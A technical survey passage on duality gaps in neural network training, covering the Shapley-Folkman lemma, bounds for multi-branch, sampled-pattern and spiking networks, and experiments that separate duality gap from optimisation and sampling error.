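The convex hull of the set {0, 1} contains the point ½, which is at a distance of ½ from the set. If we average ten numbers, each chosen from this set, the possible results are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so every point between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of one of them. Kerdreux and colleagues show the same effect in the plane with a four-pointed star whose sides bend inwards. The average of ten copies almost fills the star's convex hull, a diamond.

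The Shapley–Folkman lemma, which Starr (1969) first published in a study of markets, concerns sums of sets in d-dimensional space. The sum of several sets contains every point obtained by adding one point from each set. Any point in the convex hull of this sum can be written as a sum of one point per set, with at most d of these points taken from the convex hull of their set rather than from the set itself. The bound d does not depend on the number of sets.

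The proof uses Carathéodory's theorem. Each set's contribution to the sum is a convex combination of points from that set. If there are N sets, we add N coordinates to each point to record which set it came from. The sum is then a nonnegative combination of vectors with d + N entries, and the theorem reduces it to at most d + N of them. Each set needs at least one vector, so at most d sets use more than one.

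### A bound that does not grow with the number of terms

Aubin and Ekeland (1976) used the Shapley-Folkman lemma to bound the duality gap of problems that minimise a sum f₁(x₁) + … + f_N(x_N) subject to k linear constraints that tie the variables together. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont, 2024) gives the example of an operator who schedules N power plants to meet electricity demand in k time periods.

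Each term contributes k + 1 numbers to the total, namely its cost and its share of each constraint. P is the lowest cost that satisfies the constraints in the sum of these N sets of vectors, and D is the lowest such cost in the convex hull of the sum. By the lemma, at most k + 1 terms in the dual's optimum are mixtures. Replace each of these mixtures by its average xᵢ. The constraints still hold because they are linear, and the cost of the term rises by at most ρ(fᵢ), the largest difference between fᵢ and its convex envelope. Therefore

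P − D ≤ (k + 1) × the largest ρ(fᵢ)

The upper bound does not depend on the number of terms, N. If the total cost grows with N while k stays fixed, the gap becomes a negligible fraction of the total cost.

Udell and Boyd (2016) sharpened this bound to the sum of the k largest ρ(fᵢ). Bi and Tang (2016), in *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation*, also count how many points each mixture uses. The mixtures together use at most k more points than there are terms, so if k terms are mixtures, each mixes only two points. This tightens the bound when two-point mixtures lower the cost less than larger mixtures can. For the function that returns the smallest coordinate of a point in the unit cube, a two-point mixture lowers the cost by at most ½, while ρ approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

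Kerdreux and colleagues allow a small violation of the constraints in exchange for fewer mixtures. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* derives a slightly better bound under an assumption it calls pointedness of the convex hull. Aubin and Ekeland's theorem shows only that a solution within the bound exists. Udell and Boyd give a randomised algorithm that finds one with probability one, but it has to optimise over the whole solution set of the convexified problem. The algorithm of Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont uses the optimal dual value instead, and its solution meets the original bound up to an arbitrarily small error.

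The bound does not apply directly to neural networks trained with a general loss. The neurons jointly determine the n outputs, so k is at least n. The set of output vectors that a single neuron can produce is also not convex, which makes ρ infinite.

### Networks with many branches

In *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex*, Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov avoid both obstacles by choosing a loss for which the branches share only one number. Their network averages the outputs of I branches:

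f(x) = (f₁(x) + … + f_I(x))/I

Each branch can have any depth and any continuous activation, and its weights wᵢ lie in a bounded, closed and convex set. The labels y are 1 or −1, and the loss on an example is the hinge loss with margin τ, max(0, 1 − y f(x)/τ). Training minimises the average loss while keeping the average of hᵢ(wᵢ) over the branches at most B, where hᵢ is a convex penalty such as weight decay.

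The dual has a single multiplier λ ≥ 0, for the cap:

D = max over λ ≥ 0: [min over all weights: average loss + (λ/I) Σᵢ hᵢ(wᵢ)] − λB

The theorem, for large enough τ, is

(P − D)/Δ ≤ 2/I

where Δ measures the non-convexity of the worst branch. To compute it, define a branch's own loss as the average of 1 − y fᵢ(x)/τ. For given weights w, take the lowest loss that the branch can reach with a penalty no larger than h(w), and subtract the convex envelope of the branch's loss at w. Δ is the largest such difference over all weights and branches. Dividing by it makes the result independent of the scale of the loss.

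The proof follows Aubin and Ekeland's. Each branch contributes a pair of numbers, its penalty and its loss, both divided by I. These pairs lie in a plane, so by the Shapley–Folkman lemma at most two branches need to be mixtures at the dual's optimum. Averaging the weights in a mixture does not raise the penalty, because hᵢ is convex, and some weights with no larger penalty have a loss within Δ of the mixture's. Replacing the mixture with those weights therefore raises the average loss by at most Δ/I. Bi and Tang's version of the lemma leaves only one mixture here, which improves the bound from 2Δ/I to Δ/I.

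### What the margin assumption does

The proof requires τ to be larger than y f(x) for every example and every allowed choice of weights. The loss is then never zero and equals 1 − y f(x)/τ, which is affine in the network's output, so the network's average loss is the average of its branches' losses. The theorem covers any data distribution, including distributions over infinitely many examples, because the proof uses only this average.

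The assumption also removes much of what makes training hard. Correctly classified examples count as much as misclassified ones, so the network can make up for a bad output on one example with a larger output on another. On the two-point data set, a two-layer ReLU neuron with hidden weight u and output weight a has average loss 1 − au/(2τ), whichever of the two inputs it responds to. One neuron is then as good as any number of them, whereas with squared loss and β = 0.1 a single neuron had a gap of 0.405.

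Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov leave the extension to other losses open, but the lemma gives a weaker bound for any convex loss with a bounded slope. For these losses, the branches share n outputs as well as the cap, so up to n + 1 branches can be mixtures, and the bound is of order n/I instead of 1/I. This bound is useful only when there are many more branches than examples.

A three-layer example shows how the gap shrinks. Each branch has three weights u, v and a between −1 and 1, with ReLUs after the first two layers, and its penalty h is half the sum of the squared weights. We take τ = 2, which is large enough because no output exceeds 1. On the two-point data set, the best branch with penalty 3s/2 has all its weights equal to √s and a loss of 1 − s^(3/2)/4. We set the cap to B = 3/4, so s can average at most ½.

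With one branch, s = ½ and P ≈ 0.912. The dual mixes a branch with s = 1 and a branch with s = 0, so D = 0.875 and the gap is about 0.037. With two branches, one can have s = 1 and the other s = 0, so the gap is zero. With three, one has s = 1, one has s = 0 and one has s = ½, so the gap is a third of the one-branch gap. In general, with I branches, the gap is zero when I is even and about 0.037/I when I is odd.

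In this example Δ is about 0.203, so the theorem gives 0.41/I, eleven times the actual gap for odd I. Much of the excess comes from averaging weights. The settings (u, v, a) = (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) both give the lowest loss, 0.75, but their average, (0, 1, 0), outputs zero everywhere. If the variable is the branch's penalty instead of its weights, Udell and Boyd's bound gives 1/(27I), or about 0.037/I, which is close to the actual gap for odd I.

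### Why this gap shrinks instead of vanishing

Pilanci and Ergen's proof that the gap of a two-layer ReLU network is exactly zero at a finite width concerns a different problem from the bound proportional to 1/I. Pilanci and Ergen fix the strength of weight decay and use n multipliers, one per training example. Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov cap the norm and use one multiplier, and the inner minimisation in their dual is weight-decay training with strength λ. A gap in their sense means that capped training reaches a point that weight decay does not reach at any strength. In the example above with one branch, weight decay selects s = 0 or s = 1 but never s = ½.

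Two-layer and three-layer branches also scale differently. After the rescaling for two layers, halving a neuron's output weight halves both its output and its penalty, so a fraction of a neuron is still a neuron. The mixtures left over by the lemma are therefore real networks, and the gap closes completely. In the three-layer example, halving a branch's output only reduces its penalty to 63%, so a leftover mixture has no equivalent network. With the cubic penalty, which matches the depth, the example would have no gap even for one branch.

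The factor 1/I also depends on averaging. The cap applies to the average penalty, so the total norm allowed to the network grows with I. If the branches' outputs are instead summed and the total penalty is capped at 3/4, the cap is half of what one branch needs in the example. The best network then achieves only 71% of the bidual's reduction in loss, however many branches it has. The theorem is therefore compatible with the large gap of deep parallel networks under ordinary weight decay.

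A small duality gap does not make a problem easy to solve, so the bound of Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov does not support their conclusion that a deep network with infinitely many branches is as easy to train as a convex problem. They also note that evaluating the dual function is hard.

### Dropping the cone constraints

For two-layer ReLU networks, Kim and Pilanci bound a different error, which comes from simplifying the finite convex program. That program has the right optimal value but too many activation patterns to list. They drop the cone constraints and sample the patterns.

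Without the constraints, each pair of vectors aᵢ and bᵢ merges into a single free vector wᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, and the program becomes

minimise over wᵢ: ½‖Σᵢ SᵢXwᵢ − y‖² + β Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖

Each wᵢ acts as a linear neuron with a fixed gate, the pattern Sᵢ, which no longer has to match the neuron's own weights, so the optimal value either stays the same or falls. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 1 and −1, a ReLU network needs one neuron for each label, and its minimum norm is 2. In the relaxed program, a single neuron whose gate is active on both examples can have the weights (1, −1), with norm √2.

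Returning to the original program requires writing each wᵢ as a difference of two vectors in its cone. Kim and Pilanci define the sharpness of a cone in a given direction as the smallest total length of two cone vectors whose difference is the unit vector in that direction. In two dimensions, the sharpness in the worst direction is 2 for a cone with a 60-degree opening and 11.5 for a 10-degree opening, and it grows without bound as the cone narrows. In one dimension the sharpness is 1, which is why the constraints are redundant for the two-point data set.

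Their theorem assumes that the entries of X are independent standard Gaussian numbers, that n/d is a fixed number of at least 1, and that d is large. If one draws a cone at random, its sharpness is then, with high probability, at most

2 + 200 (n/d)^(3/2) √(log 2n)

in every direction. Restoring the constraints for the sampled patterns raises the optimal value by at most this factor.

### Sampled patterns and the resulting algorithm

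Kim and Pilanci sample a pattern by drawing a Gaussian weight vector g and recording which examples satisfy xᵀg ≥ 0. They compare the relaxed program on these samples with the relaxed program on all patterns, using two bounds:

- With enough samples, the sampled value is at most √2 β‖y‖/√μ, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of SXXᵀS over random patterns S.
- The value with all patterns is at least Gβ‖y‖/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of X. This follows from the dual, with multipliers proportional to the labels. G is at least ½ when β is not too large.

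The labels and β cancel in the ratio. For Gaussian data, μ is at least d/10 and σ is at most √2(√n + √d), so the ratio is at most a constant that depends only on n/d. When n = d, this constant is about 25, and a number of sampled patterns proportional to log n is enough for the bound to hold. So few patterns are enough because each comes with d free weights. The bound also depends on the group penalty. If the program penalised squared lengths instead, its optimal value would fall in proportion to the number of sampled patterns, and no such bound could hold.

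Combining the two steps gives the main theorem. With high probability, the program with sampled patterns and cone constraints has an optimal value of at most C√(log 2n) times the optimum of the original training problem. The same chain of inequalities shows that dropping the constraints from the full program lowers its value by at most a factor of this order. (The detailed version of the theorem requires G < ½, but its last step needs G ≥ ½.)

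The algorithm samples m/2 patterns, solves the convex program with an interior-point method in on the order of d³m³ operations, and translates the solution into a network with at most m neurons. Its running time is polynomial in n and d, whereas the exact program's is not. This is compatible with Wang and Pilanci's hardness result, which rules out much closer approximation for a different loss and on worst-case data.

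The theorem's constants are large. For n = d = 1,000, the guaranteed factor is about 9,900, and it grows with the square of n/d. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales when the numbers of examples and features grow together, but gives little assurance for any particular data set.

The theorem also implies a bound on the duality gap that Kim and Pilanci do not state. They assume that the network has at least m* neurons, in which case there is no gap, but their inequalities also hold for narrower networks whose width is at least 320(√(n/d) + 1)² log(n/δ), where δ is part of the allowed probability of failure. The optimal value P is then at most C√(log 2n) times D. For n = d and δ = 0.01, this minimum width is smaller than n only when n exceeds about 18,500.

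Every stationary point of the training problem is a global optimum of the convex program restricted to that point's patterns. If fewer than half of the random initial patterns change during training, and the ones that change are a random selection, the rest act as a random sample. Kim and Pilanci conclude that ordinary gradient methods then reach a stationary point within a factor of order √(log n) of the optimum. Much of the argument depends on the assumption about the patterns, since it limits how far training can move the neurons.

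Feng and Pilanci rely on a stronger claim from earlier work, that under mild conditions the sampled program has the same optimal solution as the full one. The claim holds when the sample includes the patterns that some optimal network uses. On the two-point data set, each draw gives one of two equally likely patterns, so ten draws miss one of them with probability 0.2%. With many features, a sample of practical size contains only a tiny fraction of the patterns, and one usually cannot check whether it includes those an optimal network uses.

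### Sampled patterns in spiking networks

*Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* proves a similar bound for shallow networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The network must fit the labels exactly, and the convex program minimises the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients on the firing patterns. Let p be the program's optimal value with all patterns and pₘ its optimal value with m random ones.

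The bound uses the matrix Γ, the average of aaᵀ over random firing patterns a. Define

q = yᵀΓ⁻¹y and r = the largest |aᵀΓ⁻¹y| over all patterns a

The multipliers Γ⁻¹y/r satisfy every constraint of the dual, so p is at least q/r. For the other direction, fit the labels with the sampled patterns, using the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. When m is large enough, the sampled average of aaᵀ is close to Γ, and the absolute values of these coefficients add up to at most √(q/(1 − η)), where η is the tolerated sampling error. Hence

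p ≤ pₘ ≤ (r/√q)(1 − η)^(−1/2) p

with probability at least 1 − δ. The required m is 2μ log(n/δ)/η², where μ is now the largest value of aᵀΓ⁻¹a and is at least n.

For a two-layer threshold network on the two-point data set, the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with probability ½. Then q = 4 and r = 2, so r/√q = 1. The lower bound q/r is 2, which is the exact value of p. With η = ½ and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 60 samples to guarantee a factor of 1.41. Six samples contain both patterns with probability about 97%, and pₘ = p whenever they do.

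The guarantee weakens on larger data sets. For Gaussian inputs with 20 features, the paper reports r/√q ≈ 23 at n = 200 and 42 at n = 600, roughly proportional to √n. The measured ratio pₘ/p with 16n patterns is smaller, at 10.4 and 19.1, but grows at the same rate. The theorem guarantees its bound only with about 1,000n patterns or more. A firing pattern has one coefficient per output, rather than the d free weights of a ReLU pattern, so fitting n arbitrary labels takes at least n firing patterns.

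The theorem covers two-layer threshold networks, spiking networks with one hidden layer, and sums of small spiking sub-networks, but not standard deep networks.

### Standard deep networks

For standard ReLU networks with three or more layers, a crude bound on the gap follows from the bidual under the norm budget t. Suppose that an optimal solution of the bidual has N branches with output weights a₁, …, a_N, so that D(t) = Σⱼ‖aⱼ‖. Place the branches side by side in one standard network, without connections between them. They now have to share the budget t in each of the L − 2 early matrices. A branch that receives a fraction sⱼ of the norm must multiply its output weights by 1/sⱼ^(L−2) to keep its output the same. The squares of the fractions add up to 1, and the best division gives

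P(t) ≤ (Σⱼ‖aⱼ‖^(2/L))^(L/2) ≤ N^((L−2)/2) D(t)

The bound holds for any data if the hidden layers are wide enough to contain all the branches. By Carathéodory's theorem, the number of branches N need not exceed nc for n examples and c outputs. On the two-point data set with labels 1 and −1, the bound is exact at three and four layers. It is also exact for linear networks with one branch for each singular value.

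For networks with one output and three layers, P(t) is at most √n times D(t), where n is the number of training examples. This is a factor of about 32 for 1,000 examples. The largest ratio among the worked examples of this kind is √2. It is an open question whether other data sets come closer to √n, and therefore whether the gap of a standard ReLU network with one output stays moderate or grows with n.

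No comparable guarantee exists for sampled patterns in deep ReLU networks, where each pattern depends on the patterns of the previous layer. Kim and Pilanci leave multi-layer networks, convolutional networks and transformers to future work, as well as the removal of the logarithmic factor for two layers. They suggest but do not prove that their result may extend beyond Gaussian inputs to other rotationally symmetric distributions.

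## Numerical experiments

Most numerical work on convex training compares the objective value of a network trained by gradient descent with that of a convex program. The difference may be a duality gap, but it can also arise because training stopped at a poor network or because the program lacks some activation patterns. Papers use the word "gap" in all of these cases.

### One number, three causes

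On the two-point data set with β = 0.1, an objective of 0.595 can appear in place of 0.19 for three unrelated reasons.

| Case | Value found | P | D | Name of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network of width 1 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.19 | Duality gap |
| Width 2, training stuck on the plateau | 0.595 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Optimisation error |
| Convex program with only the pattern S₁ | 0.595 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Sampling error |

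The excess is 0.405 each time. The duality gap P − D is a property of the training problem, so no algorithm can reduce it. The optimisation error is the objective of a trained network minus P, and a better run can remove it. The sampling error is the value of the convex program on a subset of patterns minus its value on all of them, and using more patterns can remove it.

Solvers report yet another number, their own primal-dual gap, which measures only how accurately they have solved the program in hand.

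The difference between a trained network's objective and a dual bound includes both the optimisation error and the duality gap. Separating them requires the optimal primal value P or a theorem that the duality gap is zero.

### Gradient descent against the two-layer optimum

Pilanci and Ergen began with a problem small enough to solve exactly. The inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the labels are 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, and each neuron has a bias. These data allow only ten activation patterns, so the full program has 40 variables. They ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from ten random starts at each of the widths 8, 15 and 50. At width 8, runs got stuck above the optimum, and more runs reached it as the width grew. Solving the program took about 1.2 seconds, while SGD took 421 seconds.

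Five neurons are always enough to close the duality gap for five examples, so the gap is zero at all three widths. The failures at width 8 are therefore due entirely to optimisation error. Extra neurons made the optimum easier to find but did not lower it.

A second test used 50 points in the plane, labels of 1 and −1, the hinge loss and 50 hidden neurons. SGD ended at 0.0032, the full program at 0.0026, and a program with 50 randomly chosen patterns at 0.0028. There is again no gap, because the width equals the number of examples. The optimisation error is therefore about 0.0006, or 23% of the optimum, and the sampling error about 0.0002, or 8%. Here the random patterns gave a lower value than SGD and took 1.5 seconds instead of 890. On a harder data set, with a negative example placed near the positive ones, every SGD run got stuck at a value well above those of both programs.

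The full program is too large to solve on larger datasets. For 106 images with 100 features each, taken from two classes of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs), there are nearly 2¹⁰⁶ patterns if the data have full rank. Pilanci and Ergen tried three ways of choosing a subset of these patterns and compared the results with a network of width 12 trained by SGD.

| Method | Training objective | Test accuracy |
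|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0042 | 62.75% |
| Patterns of the trained network plus random ones | 0.0022 | 66.80% |
| Patterns of the untrained network | 0.0032 | 60.15% |
| Untrained network's patterns, adjusted by a heuristic | 0.0032 | 60.20% |

The difference between 0.0042 and 0.0022 may not all be optimisation error of SGD. The program allows two neurons for every pattern, one with a positive and one with a negative output weight, so its solution can be wider than the network it came from. Yin and Lesage-Landry object to such comparisons for this reason. Twelve neurons are also far fewer than 106, so even the best network of width 12 may have an objective value well above the dual value. Without knowing the best value at width 12, we cannot tell how much of the 0.0020 SGD could have avoided.

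SGD sometimes reaches the convex optimum. When Pilanci and Ergen used it to train a two-layer linear convolutional network with 30 filters on 387 CIFAR-10 images, all five runs did so, with a final objective of 0.804 against 0.803 for the convex program.

### Adding branches

The experiments in *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex* address the idea that wider networks have smaller gaps, but they measure how often training succeeds rather than the gap itself. Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov generated 1,000 examples with ten features and labelled them with a ReLU network of 11 hidden neurons. They then trained networks of various widths with the hinge loss, 100 times each. The number of runs that came within 10⁻⁵ of the global minimum was 2 at width 10, 9 at width 11, 30 at width 16 and 75 at width 21.

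A rising success rate does not imply a shrinking gap. At least one run reached the minimum at every width, even at 10, which is one neuron fewer than in the network that generated the labels. If the weights have no cap, as the description of the experiment suggests, the minimum hinge loss should be zero. Since the loss is never negative, the dual value would also be zero. The gap would then be zero in every row, even though the success rate rises from 2% to 75%.

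They also plotted the loss on a plane through three networks that SGD had reached from different starts. On the synthetic data, the plot has many local minima with ten neurons and none with 1,000. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the loss for networks with one hidden layer looked almost convex at 100 branches of eight neurons. When each branch had three hidden layers of eight neurons, the loss on CIFAR-10 needed 50,000 branches to look almost convex. That network has about 1.2 billion weights, so a plane through three points can miss nearly all of the loss surface. A zero duality gap also does not require a convex surface, since the two-weight linear network has a non-convex objective and no gap. The experiments also set the hinge margin τ to 1, whereas the theorem needs a margin larger than any output of the network.

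In 2021, Ergen and Pilanci ran a closer test for three-layer ReLU sub-networks by comparing SGD with a convex optimum. They drew five examples with two features from a Gaussian distribution and generated the labels with a random network of five branches, each with three first-layer neurons. SGD runs tended to get stuck when the trained network had few branches, but all five runs reached the value of the convex program when it had more. The duality gap is zero here with five or more branches, so any excess of the SGD objective over the convex optimum is then optimisation error. With fewer branches, part of the excess may be a duality gap.

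On six small data sets from the public UCI repository, they trained ten branches with seven first-layer neurons each. The convex program reached a lower training objective than SGD on all six. SGD's objective was higher by amounts ranging from 2% on the fertility data (0.1250 against 0.1224) to 31% on breast tissue (0.5219 against 0.3979), and was more than double on one set where both values are close to zero. The convex program also had the lower test error on five of the six sets. The exception was the fertility data, where its test error was 0.505, against 0.355 for SGD.

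These convex programs cannot include every activation pattern. The breast-tissue data have 106 examples and nine features, which allows roughly 6 × 10¹¹ patterns in the first layer alone if the inputs are in general position. The reported convex values are therefore probably upper bounds on the convex optimum, and SGD may be further from it than the table suggests. As with the CIFAR-10 subset, though, ten branches may be too few for a zero duality gap, so SGD's excess loss could come from the gap as well as from SGD failing to reach the optimum.

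Ergen and Pilanci sampled the patterns for the full CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) data sets, which have 50,000 and 60,000 training images, and plotted accuracy against time. The convex model did better, but none of the three quantities can be determined from accuracy.

### The cost of missing patterns

Yin and Lesage-Landry avoid the problem of unequal widths. They train a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons by SGD with weight decay, then solve the convex program with each neuron's activation pattern and the sign of its output weight fixed. The result is a network of at most 100 neurons, so any improvement is a lower bound on SGD's optimisation error. They also solve the program with a random half of the patterns, allowing both signs for each. Averaged over ten runs, the objective changed as follows relative to SGD.

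| Data set | All 100 patterns | A random 50 |
|---|---|---|
| servo | 23.7% lower | 14.0% lower |
| machine | 9.7% lower | 5.6% lower |
| solar | 3.8% lower | 3.2% higher |
| rastrigin (synthetic) | 3.9% lower | 13.1% higher |
| wine | 1.6% lower | 75.6% higher |

On the servo data, the SGD network was at least 31% above the optimum. On the wine data, the 1.6% improvement may mean that SGD came close to the optimum, or that it settled on poor patterns that the program then had to keep. A dual bound could distinguish these cases, but the paper gives none. The last column shows that using half of the trained network's patterns can be much worse than using all of them.

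*Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* measures the sampling error against a known optimum. Parallel spiking sub-networks with a wide enough first layer can produce all binary firing patterns, so their smallest ℓ1 norm is 2 when the labels include both 1 and −1. With 200 examples, the norm was 35 times the optimum for 300 random patterns and ten times for 3,200. With 600 examples, it was still 22 times the optimum for 4,800 patterns.

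The paper uses the same reference value, 2, for two-layer threshold networks, but these networks cannot produce every pattern when there are many more examples than features. Unless a hyperplane separates the labels, the networks' true optimum is higher than 2, so the ratios reported for them overstate the sampling error.

In their work on preference learning, Feng and Pilanci call the effect of sampling "negligible" based on Kim and Pilanci's theorem, even though the theorem has large constants. The wine and spiking results show that the effect can be large, although neither experiment uses the kind of features that a language model produces.

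### Spiking networks on three tasks

The main experiments in the spiking-network paper start from a practical problem. Without knowing the optimal value, one cannot tell whether a spiking network performs badly because of the optimiser or the architecture.

On small instances with 23 training examples, the experiment sampled 15 million random settings of the hidden weights and solved the convex program over all the distinct patterns they produced. The solutions used few of these patterns. They used two for addition in each of three runs, between 2 and 17 for a task on the first and last elements of a sequence (first-last-XOR), and between 6 and 22 for handwritten digits shown as a sequence (sequential MNIST). The theorem allows up to 24.

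The solver's primal-dual gap was below 3 × 10⁻⁸ in these runs, but this certifies the optimum only over the patterns found. Twenty-three examples have about 8.4 million possible binary patterns, and the draws had not found all the patterns that the network can produce.

The larger experiments compare the test accuracy of three methods. The convex program takes its patterns from random weights, a trained network or a reservoir, and the table shows the best of these variants. Surrogate-gradient training replaces the derivative of the spike, which is zero almost everywhere, with a smooth function. The reservoir baseline keeps a recurrent network fixed and trains only its output weights. T is the number of time steps.

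| Task | Convex program | Surrogate gradients | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 2 | 0.954 | 0.542 | 0.904 |
| Addition, base 3 | 0.366 | 0.238 | 0.407 |
| Addition, base 5 | 0.232 | 0.178 | 0.357 |
| First-last-XOR, T = 6 | 1.000 | 0.737 | 1.000 |
| First-last-XOR, T = 14 | 0.544 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| Sequential MNIST, T = 4 | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.508 |

The best convex variant on base-2 addition took its patterns from a network trained with surrogate gradients. This suggests that such training can produce useful patterns but poor output weights for them. On sequential MNIST, the best convex variant used an analogue readout instead of a binary one, so the theorem about spike patterns does not apply to it.

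The solver's gap stayed below 10⁻⁶ throughout, and the programs fitted the training data in most settings. The differences among the variants with a binary readout therefore come from their patterns, not from the solver's performance. These results do not test the claim that the duality gap is zero, because test accuracy measures performance on new data and the theorem concerns only the training objective.

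### Dual values as a measure of progress

Two papers from 2026 measure distance from the optimum without a long reference run, both for convex problems. *Fenchel-Young Duality Gaps* (Aubin-Frankowski and De Castro, 2026) studies objectives that add a convex data-fitting term to a convex penalty. For any candidate solution and dual vector, it splits the difference between the primal and dual objectives into two non-negative parts. One part is zero when the dual vector matches the candidate's residuals, and the other is zero when the dual vector matches the penalty.

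Their main example, a penalty on the total variation of a measure, has the same form as the bidual of a two-layer network, so one can try the split on the two-point data. For the stuck network, whose objective is 0.595, the shrunken residuals give a certificate of 0.490. Of this, 0.409 comes from the mismatch between the dual vector and the residuals, and 0.081 comes from the penalty.

Aubin-Frankowski and De Castro tested the certificate on two convex problems, recovering a sparse vector and recovering a low-rank matrix from 120 random measurements. They used variants of Lion-K and Muon, two deep-learning optimisers, adapted to handle the penalty exactly. The certificate fell steadily towards zero over 10,000 iterations and always stayed above the true distance from the optimum. Checking the dual constraint takes little computation in these problems, because it involves only the largest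 entry of a vector or the largest singular value of a matrix. The same check for a ReLU network requires a search over all neurons.

*Training Under Challenge* (2026) comes closer to a real network. It trains a network with two hidden layers of tanh neurons on images of handwritten digits, freezes it, and computes its features for 256 other images. It then tests two certificates for how far a linear output layer on those features is from the best one under squared loss. This is ordinary least squares, so the true distance can be computed exactly. The better certificate was a median of 4.78 times the true distance, and 6.06 times at worst. The other was also valid, but at about 21,000 times the true distance it was too large to be useful. The "gap" here is the optimisation error of the output layer alone and does not involve the hidden layers.

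For a whole two-layer ReLU network on the spiral data, the semidefinite bound of Prakhya and colleagues does better. It limits the sum of the optimisation error and the duality gap to at most 0.35, about 2% of the objective.

### Standard deep ReLU networks

None of these experiments measures the duality gap of a standard ReLU network with three or more layers. Measuring it requires both P(t) and D(t) for some norm budget t, and both are hard to compute.

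Checking one multiplier vector for D(t) requires a non-convex search over all the weights of a branch. Gradient ascent may find a poor branch and so make inadmissible multipliers seem admissible. Suppose that on the two-point data, with three layers, the search tries only first-layer neurons with positive weights. These are inactive at the input −1, so the multipliers (1/t, −100/t) appear to satisfy the constraint. They give a false lower bound of 101/t, while P(t) is only 2.83/t. The singular-value bound avoids this error, but here it gives only half of D(t).

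A trained network's objective value is only an upper bound on P. If it equals a valid dual bound, the gap is zero, so an experiment can confirm strong duality. If it is larger than D, the gap could still be zero, because a better network might exist. Confirming a positive gap requires a lower bound on P that is greater than D, which the dual cannot provide because D is its maximum.

Suppose a three-layer network trained on the two-point data with β = 0.1 gets stuck with zero output at the input −1. Its objective is then 0.645 at best, and the lower bound is 0.232. Of the difference of 0.413, 0.355 is optimisation error and 0.058 is duality gap, but one can separate the two only by calculating P by hand.

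With two layers and few examples, one can compute P by enumerating the activation patterns, because the problem is convex once the patterns are fixed. With three layers, fixing the patterns of both hidden layers does not make the problem convex, even for a handful of examples, because it still contains a product of weight matrices and the neurons of the last hidden layer still share the first hidden layer.
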